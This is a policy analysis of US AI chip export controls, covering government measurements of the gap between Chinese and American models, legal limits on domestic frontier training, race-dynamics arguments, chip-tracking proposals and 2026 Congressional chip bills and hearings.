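CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so it may not be a neutral judge of whether the department's policy is working. But it commits to a set of tests before seeing the results, and it publishes its method. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. For each model it estimates an ability θ, and for each task a difficulty δ, that best fit this formula:

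Probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

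CAISI measures the gap in months by finding an older American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months older. The difference comes mostly from tests DeepSeek did not report. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97% and 100%. CAISI's private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can prepare models for well-known public tests, even by accident.

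In June 2026 Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. These results are close to the longer record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many tests in a similar way. On that index, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

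Kimi K3 made it harder to tell whether the controls have held China back. It beat the leading American models in a comparison of web-page coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its release as the end of the American advantage. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. A week after the release, Bloomberg Intelligence published an estimate that the performance gap had already narrowed to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

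Other analysts estimated a larger gap for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis. That index gives more than half its weight to office-style tasks and short coding problems, which developers can readily train for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four.

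*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability, where good scores are harder to fake. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target program about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The results are preliminary and cover only one skill, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the American lead has gone.

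These estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The gap can also be measured by how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 projected that the first Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would arrive between late December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to 11 months after the announcement. This projection assumes that past trends continue. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because of the chip controls.

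### The cost to American companies

Export controls also cost American companies sales. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. After the controls were announced, the suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in market value, relative to what the wider market would predict. Their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and they became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. The study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so it doesn't estimate the cost of the AI chip rules.

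Nvidia has probably lost less than its missing Chinese sales suggest, because when chips are scarce, it can sell to American cloud companies what it cannot sell to Alibaba. It cannot do this with chips made specially for China, which is why the H20 letter cost it $4.5 billion. Huawei has gained some of the business Nvidia lost. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia takes in roughly that much every ten days.

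### Did the controls buy a lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that they have given the United States a lead it would not otherwise have. In their view, the controls explain why Chinese companies are short of computing power while American ones build sites more than ten times as large as Horinger, and why DeepSeek is still reluctant to train on Huawei's chips. Chris McGuire, who favors tighter controls, adds in a conversation with Froman that Chinese developers have become more dependent on American technology. Kimi K3, for example, is so large that users have to run it on advanced data-center chips, nearly all of which are American.

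The argument does not explain the models as well. China has a seventh of America's computing power, but it has not fallen steadily behind, as it should have if computing power decided the race. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Nine months later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index but took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly an eightieth as many. A follower can use much less computing power by learning from published research and from the leader's mistakes.

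Chinese developers may also be learning from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies and the White House accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a massive scale. If they are right, the gap in quality is small partly because Chinese developers have access to American models, which the chip controls could not have prevented. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training, so chips still matter for the rest.

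There is also no good measurement from before the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rule, so we can't use it to determine whether the gap would have been three months or seven without the controls. American companies have held back some of their strongest models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz wrote about Kimi K3 that "the months are denser now", meaning that as AI improves faster, being six months behind makes a bigger difference in what a model can do.

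### Or did they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. China's chip output seems to support this. Huawei will nearly double its Ascend production in 2026, and other companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, are expanding production of their own chips. Epoch AI describes how developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips could help Huawei improve, because they have to use its chips and find faults in the software, which Huawei fixes, making its next chips easier to use. Nvidia built much of its own advantage this way.

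China was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. Its government set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, and Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, but nobody can say by how much. China is still far from self-sufficient, since Huawei needs foreign memory for a third of this year's chips.

Critics usually conclude that Washington should sell China more chips so that developers there stay with Nvidia. For now, this would barely reduce Huawei's sales, because Huawei is short of memory and could still sell every chip it makes. But it would add a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The case for selling is stronger in the long run, since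 developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to help Huawei fix its software. Even then, Beijing would have to let its companies buy the chips.

The self-sufficiency argument also applies much more to finished chips than to the memory and machines needed to make them. Huawei gains customers if Nvidia stops selling processors to China, but it has more trouble supplying them if Samsung stops selling memory and ASML stops selling its best machines. Both kinds of restriction give Chinese manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes. However, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

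## Do the controls limit frontier developers in the United States?

The chip controls place almost no limit on a company that buys chips and trains a model inside the United States. The company doesn't need an export license, however large or dangerous the model might be, because nothing leaves the country. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country.

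The controls don't seem to restrict chip sales within the United States, even to Chinese-owned companies. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed licenses to supply Chinese companies' foreign branches. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement covers only "destinations outside the United States". A seller needs a license to send H200s to a Beijing company's data center in Frankfurt, but apparently not to its data center in Virginia.

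### One order in four places

Suppose Nvidia has an order for 10,000 H200s, with a total TPP of 158 million. The table shows how the rules treat four possible buyers.

| Buyer | License needed for the chips? | What BIS wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| American lab in Texas | No | Nothing |
| The same lab in Malaysia | No, if the seller files reports | Who owns the lab, and whether it rents computing to Chinese companies |
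| Malaysian cloud firm renting 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company | Yes, on two grounds | Who the customers are and how much computing they get |
| Cloud firm in China | Yes | Whether American customers have enough chips, who will use these ones, and how fast they are |

The Texas lab could use all 10,000 chips for one training run without telling BIS anything about the model. It could then sell access to customers in most of the world, because BIS generally does not treat such access as an export.

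The Malaysian branch would need a license if it were not American-owned, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers Malaysia a high-risk country for diversion. The seller files the reports that replace the license, according to Morrison Foerster. These reports are a check on where the chips go, and the lab can train whatever it likes on the chips. The lab would need a license only if it started renting Chinese companies more than the limit of 12 million TPP, or 757 H200s.

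The Malaysian cloud firm exceeds that limit because 1,000 H200s have a TPP of 15.8 million. It also needs a license because it is in Malaysia and is not American-owned. If its Chinese customer used the chips only to recommend videos, the exemption for recommender systems would remove the license requirement based on TPP but not the one based on location and ownership.

Under the January 2026 policy, BIS would review the order from the buyer in China case by case if Nvidia had already shipped at least 20,000 H200s to American customers. If the order were for faster B200s, BIS would presume denial for that buyer, and the outcomes in the other three cases would not change.

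BIS asks who will use the chips and, for some buyers, whether the use is military. It doesn't limit the model's size or abilities in any of the four cases, or ask for evidence that the model is safe.

### Foreign staff, foreign data centers and weapons work

According to BIS's *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague at a meeting in California could therefore require a license. American AI labs employ many researchers from China, so this rule could have seriously constrained them.

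BIS chose not to apply the deemed export rule to the chip controls. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of the regulation as it stood in June 2026, exempts deemed exports from the license requirements for AI chips and the technology behind them. BIS amended the regulation in November but did not mention this exemption in its summary of the changes. The technology covered by these controls is also know-how for making chips, and the control list has no separate entry for a lab's methods for training models.

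The deemed export rules still affect chipmakers, so they matter more to Intel than to OpenAI. A company generally needs a license before it shows a newly hired Chinese citizen how to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced factories.

The Diffusion Rule would have placed more requirements on frontier developers, through its security standards for overseas data centers and its control on model weights. BIS has since removed the control on weights, so developers can store them in most countries without a license under the chip controls. They still cannot supply embargoed countries or companies on the Entity List.

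One part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does apply to Americans at home. It gives the government power over Americans, "wherever located", when their activities relate to weapons or to foreign military or intelligence services. A lab in Texas that adapted a model to help a foreign missile program would need a license even if the work never left its own servers. The U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to deny the license if the work would make a "material contribution" to the weapon.

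BIS might try to extend this power to the training of dangerous models by arguing that building a model capable of designing a pathogen "may support" biological weapons. It relied on a similarly broad reading in 2022 to restrict Americans' work in Chinese chip plants. But the statute refers to "specific" weapons, and a general-purpose model is not built for any particular one. The same part of ECRA directs the President to maintain American leadership in science and technology, a goal that is hard to reconcile with using the law to restrict American labs.

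### American customers first

The January 2026 policy may help American developers, because its conditions put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. According to the Federal Register, BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding the "capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

This protection covers only chips for use in the United States, so it would help the lab with its order for Texas but not its order for Malaysia. The amounts approved for China are also fairly small. Even if all the chips BIS approved by May 2026 were H200s, they would make up less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia is expected to produce that year.

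The controls as a whole have probably helped American labs much more than they have limited them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and the other newly restricted destinations had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely be buying many of its best chips today, and American companies would have to wait longer or pay more. For anyone who thinks frontier AI is advancing too fast, this is a drawback, because it gives more computing power to the developers who are already ahead.

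### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Some supporters think the controls indirectly make American AI safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model, to become good enough to detect dangerous flaws, but feared that very powerful models would arrive first. He thought well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of a clear lead to make this research more reliable before going further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would allow extra months of safety work at the critical moment.

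A simple model from 2013 shows when this could work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is:

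s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and e is enmity, or how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Enmity runs from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

The formula follows from the second team's choice. It can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ / e. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5.

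A bigger lead makes the winner more careful, as Amodei hopes, but the lead that matters is the one over the second-place team. For a leading American lab, that team is usually another American lab. The chip controls don't slow that rival down, and may help it get chips.

The labs' policies suggest that they worry about each other. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, reasoning that a pause by one company would achieve little while competitors carried on. Neither company limited this reasoning to Chinese rivals. The US lead over China has also averaged about seven months since 2023, which is shorter than Amodei hoped.

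Some evidence points the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Limiting access would have achieved much less if a Chinese developer had been about to publish an equally capable model. By one projection, no Chinese developer would match Mythos Preview for nine to 11 months. The lead gave Anthropic time, though Anthropic used it to delay a release and kept developing stronger models.

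Supporters of the controls could also reply that Congress, unlike any single lab, could slow every American developer at once, so that none would fall behind the others. The size of the US lead over China would then determine how long the country could wait. I find this the most convincing version of the argument, but it requires a law that Congress has not passed.

The Trump administration has sought to reduce domestic regulation of AI. In January 2025 the President revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

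### Or do the controls feed a race?

Critics think the controls make both countries less careful. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody can win an AI arms race between the United States and China. They said the restrictions push China to develop its own technology faster and damage the trust the two governments would need to manage shared dangers.

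In the 2013 model, this would mean that the controls raise enmity as well as the leader's advantage. If they raised the advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity from 0.6 to 1, the winner's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and everyone would be worse off. Nobody has measured either quantity for the real controls.

Talk of a race became common in Washington. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That March, OpenAI had cited Chinese competition when it asked the government to shield AI companies from state regulation and protect their use of copyrighted material for training. Rivalry with China has been used to argue against limits on American developers, but companies would probably make that argument even without chip controls, since they would still have Chinese competitors.

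The claim that controls prevent agreement is weaker. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, on November 1, 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules. In November 2024, about two weeks before BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments were modest and nonbinding, and a treaty that limited the training of models would require far more trust. Chinese officials did complain about the restrictions at the two governments' talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

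Relaxing the controls hasn't clearly helped limit AI either. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China in 2025, its officials linked the decision to rare earth magnets, not to any limit on AI. A government that wanted such a limit could offer to allow chip sales in exchange, but only if it had not already allowed them.

### Safety terms in chip licenses

Several researchers have proposed using export rules to control how buyers use chips after delivery. In a 2024 paper for RAND, a research organization, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described two devices that could let a chip qualify for exemption from the controls:

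- **Offline licensing.** The chip counts its own operations and stops working at a set number unless its owner installs a new digitally signed permit. A regulator could refuse to renew the permit of an owner who had broken the rules.
- **Fixed set.** The chip exchanges data at high speed only with a small group of partners chosen in advance. A buyer could run finished models on such a group but could not join thousands of chips into a cluster for frontier training.

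The fixed set revives the idea behind the October 2022 interconnect test, but it limits the size of the cluster instead of the speed of each link. A buyer would have to defeat the chip's security to get around the limit.

A license could also require the buyer to protect model weights from theft or to test models for dangerous abilities. The Diffusion Rule came close to requiring weight protection with its security standards for overseas operators. A testing requirement would be new, and BIS has few staff who could judge the results, though it could ask for help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department.

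Either kind of condition would apply only to exported chips, so it would not affect models trained in the United States. But manufacturers usually prefer to make one version of a product, so they might build the same devices into chips for American customers. The government would then have a way to limit domestic training if Congress ever gave it the authority. Some people want the government to have that option, while others fear that officials or hackers would misuse it.

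### Could chip tracking verify an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of frontier models, each would want proof that the other was complying. A location check can help count chips, but it can't show what they are computing. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in three steps:

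1. Each chip occasionally records a small snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps records of every large training run, so that an inspector can test whether a snapshot really came from a run the developer declared.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of a developer's chips. If the developer used one chip in ten for a forbidden training run, the chance of missing all of the offending chips would be 0.9 raised to the power of the number examined, which is less than 1% after 44 chips. Inspectors would need about the same number whether the developer owned 10,000 chips or a million, provided that the list they chose from included every chip.

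That last condition is the hardest to meet. American rules could require tracking in new Nvidia chips, but not in those that smugglers have already taken to China or in the ones Huawei makes. Huawei is expected to make chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could in theory complete about 750 training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's. China would therefore also have to agree to track its own chips.

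Better training methods also make it harder to set a limit, because developers can train equally capable models with fewer chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. BIS's limit for Chinese rentals is 47 times higher. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover many universities and small companies, so inspectors would have far more sites to watch.

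Chip tracking has support on both sides of the argument about racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a bid for AI dominance could provoke rivals to sabotage it, and they wanted governments to know where every advanced AI chip was. The White House's 2025 plan also recommended exploring location checks to keep chips away from hostile countries.

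### What would need a new law?

BIS could adopt some of these proposals under ECRA, but not those that regulate training within the United States.

| Proposal | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | ECRA probably allows them |
| Security or safety terms for foreign buyers | ECRA probably allows them if they serve its security aims |
| Location checks on chips sold and used in the United States | New statute |
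| Reports on large training runs in the United States | Possibly the Defense Production Act; a new statute would be safer |
| A license to train a frontier model in the United States | New statute |
| Foreign inspections of American data centers | The owners' consent, or a new statute |

For exported chips, ECRA lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to licenses, monitor shipments and require identification of controlled items where feasible. The department can also demand information from Americans and foreigners, but only as needed to carry out the export law. It could therefore ask where a lab's exported chips are, but could not easily ask about a model that the lab trained and kept at home.

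In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule under a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industries important to national defense. The rule would have required American developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and the security of their model weights. It called only for reports, so a developer could have reported a dangerous model and kept training it. BIS never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

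BIS might also use export licenses to influence what happens in the United States. It already does so in a small way by requiring companies that want to sell H200s to China to supply their American customers first. It could similarly refuse export licenses to any chipmaker that supplied American labs that lacked adequate safety practices. A court might allow this, given how much deference the D.C. Circuit showed in *Changji*, but it would be an indirect way to regulate AI. Nvidia could give up its Chinese sales, which were about 2% of its revenue in its latest reported quarter, though it would find it harder to do without licenses for Malaysia or the Gulf. Labs could also keep using the chips they already had.

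A direct limit on frontier training would need an act of Congress. Several frontier AI bills are before Congress, but none has passed. An international agreement would probably need an act too, at least if foreign inspectors were to enter private data centers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. The United States ratified it in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed a law setting out how international inspectors could visit private American plants, with a warrant if the owner refused.

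## How does executive rulemaking compare with legislation?

Officials have usually put a new chip control into force within about a month of announcing it. In 2025 they abandoned or suspended three controls, each within about four months. Controls are much harder to pass as legislation, but a President normally cannot suspend a statute in a trade deal without Congress. As of December 5, 2026, there were no reports that Congress had enacted any of the five main chip bills of the previous two years, though its leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the fiscal 2027 defense bill (the NDAA).

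### How quickly officials acted, and how long it lasted

For tighter controls, the table shows the days from announcement until companies had to comply. For looser controls, it shows the days until the change took legal effect or, for the H20, until BIS reportedly began issuing licenses.

| Action | Direction | Announced | Days to take effect | First major change afterward |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
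| Letters on the A100 and H100 | Tighter | Aug. 26, 2022 | 0 | General rule took over after 8 weeks |
| First general rule | Tighter | Oct. 7, 2022 | 14 for AI chips | Tightened after 13 months |
| Revised thresholds | Tighter | Oct. 17, 2023 | 31 | Review policy for China loosened after 26 months |
| Memory and equipment package | Tighter | Dec. 2, 2024 | 0 to 29 | Still in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Jan. 13, 2025 | 122 (planned) | Abandoned 2 days before the deadline |
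| Factory rule | Tighter | Jan. 15, 2025 | 16 | Tightened after 22 months |
| H20 letter | Tighter | Apr. 9, 2025 | 0 | Reversed after 96 days |
| End of the Diffusion Rule | Looser | May 13, 2025 | 555 | Final |
| Promise of H20 licenses | Looser | July 14, 2025 | About 25 | Overtaken by the H200 decision after 5 months |
| Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Sept. 29, 2025 | 0 | Suspended after 42 days |
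| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser | Oct. 30, 2025 | 11 | Extended to Jan. 10, 2027 |
| H200 sales to China | Looser | Dec. 8, 2025 | 38 | Still in force |
| Remote-access rule | Tighter | Nov. 16, 2026 | 3 | Still in force |

Eight of the nine tighter controls took effect within 31 days. Formally loosening controls was generally slower, but the law does not require this, since section 1762 of ECRA exempts both tightening and loosening from the usual procedures. Removing the Diffusion Rule took 555 days, but that figure overstates the practical delay because BIS stopped enforcing the rule on the day of the announcement.

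How long the controls lasted changed more than how quickly officials issued them. The controls issued from 2022 to 2024 lasted at least a year before officials rewrote or relaxed them, apart from the first letters, which a broader rule soon replaced. The three that officials reversed in 2025 lasted between 42 days and four months. The Biden administration had issued one of them, the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration itself had issued the other two, the H20 letter and the Affiliates Rule. Officials had the same legal power throughout, so the policy became unstable because they began using the controls for other purposes, especially trade talks. The table covers only nine tighter controls and two Presidents, though, so it cannot show how a different administration would behave.

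### What reversals cost companies and allies

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s is the clearest cost of a sudden rule change. The reversal three months later did not undo the damage, because by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. A company that cannot predict whether it will have a license next year has good reason to plan without one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

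Before September 29, 2025, an exporter could mostly just check a customer's name against the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule required exporters to also find out who owned the customer and add up the shares held by listed companies. Because BIS has only suspended the rule, a careful exporter has to keep its ownership records up to date for a requirement that may never apply again.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how such a rule can also disrupt an ally. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On September 30, 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took power to block the company's management decisions. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and carmakers on several continents ran short of simple chips. BIS had suspended the American rule by the time the Dutch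 government suspended its order on November 19.

The Dutch government blamed poor management at Nexperia, not the American rule. But according to Dutch court papers, American officials had warned in June that the company would probably need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption. The rule was therefore at least part of the background to the dispute, which continued after the rule was no longer in force.

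### Two bills that did not become law

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act in 2025. A version printed in the Congressional Record that September (U.S. Congress, 2025) called on the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for AI chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also called on the department to keep less advanced chips from buyers in countries of concern while American buyers were still waiting for the same chips.

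The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense bill. Nvidia argued that the problem it addressed did not exist, because the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the measure, and congressional leaders left it out of the final bill in December 2025. That month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the level at which the act called for refusing export licenses.

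BIS then adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 policy, which set conditions that put American customers first. Nvidia had to accept a version of the rule it had fought, but this version allowed the sales, and BIS could change it without Congress's approval.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government clear authority over foreign companies' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The House passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. That bill had still not become law ten months later, when BIS issued its own rule on the subject, with a weaker legal basis than the act would have provided.

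### Three measures for the defense bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in the bill is very likely to become law. In July 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reported that Banks had got his next chip bill into the Senate version. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to include two more chip bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, negotiators still had only a Senate committee's text to compare with the House bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

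The AI OVERWATCH Act was introduced in the House ten days after the H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill's congressional review process to the one for arms sales. By late 2026, according to Faisal, the bill's two main provisions would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill would also address remote access, using language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

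BIS already presumes denial of licenses to export Blackwell chips to China, so the bill's ban would mainly stop officials from reversing that policy. Supporters presented it that way. A July summary from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) said the bill "affirms" President Trump's policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said it would codify the President's prohibition.

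The original House text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), was stricter. It would have terminated every existing license for covered chips going to a country of concern, and blocked new ones until 14 days after several departments sent Congress a national security strategy. It set no deadline for that strategy, so slow drafting could have prolonged the block on new licenses indefinitely. It covered chips by processing speed, much as BIS does, but also by memory bandwidth, starting at 1,400 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth threshold would have covered the H20, which BIS's published thresholds do not cover.

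The 30-day review works as follows in the House text:

1. BIS sends two congressional committees a copy of the license application, including the buyer, the number of chips and any conditions.
2. BIS certifies that the buyer does not and will not support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and explains how the license conditions ensure this.
3. BIS also certifies that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips for Americans or the US lead in installed computing power.
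4. Congress has 30 days to enact a joint resolution against the sale. If it does not, BIS may issue the license.

Blocking a chip license at the last step would be as hard as blocking an arms sale, and Congress would have only 30 days to do it. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

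The certifications could matter more. The House text requires BIS to certify that there is enough high-bandwidth memory to meet all American demand, which an official could not honestly do during a shortage. The requirement would then amount to a ban on most sales without any vote in Congress. Banks's summary describes a looser test, that exports must not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, so the effect depends largely on the wording of the final NDAA.

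The House text would also make some exports easier by letting approved American companies move chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. The companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and meet security standards. The Diffusion Rule included similar terms for American cloud companies, but BIS has removed those terms.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia announced its own version of this requirement on November 30, 2026. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The act would also apply to AMD and other suppliers, so customers could not avoid tracking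 by switching to a competitor.

**The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own export controls with American ones. By comparison, the Netherlands took about 11 months to follow the first American controls of October 2022.

Complex machines need regular maintenance and parts, so limiting servicing would affect equipment that Chinese factories already own. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get American permission. The compromise would hurt ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, less than a ban would. But it also returns much of the decision to the officials whose discretion the other two measures would narrow.

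China's government denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave out the chip provisions to protect the American AI chip industry. Nvidia and AMD had already lobbied the administration to remove or soften them, Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

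### The hearings

The Megaspeed affair made the measures more urgent. On November 12, the day Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. House lawmakers questioned him privately for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

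The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and he gave it shortly before the hearing. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a report that this was his first public support for them. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether the country could trust companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions included why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk.

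Huang told the senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia sold its chips to computer manufacturers, which made the final users hard to identify. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. It also announced a chief compliance officer and a new board committee on export controls. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

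Huang also conceded a principle behind the GAIN AI Act, writing that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat that bill. In a PBS News interview after the hearing, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more,'* (2026), Banks accused Huang of dismissing security warnings. Huang's agreement on the principle leaves much open to dispute, since he told Senator Katie Britt that companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it.

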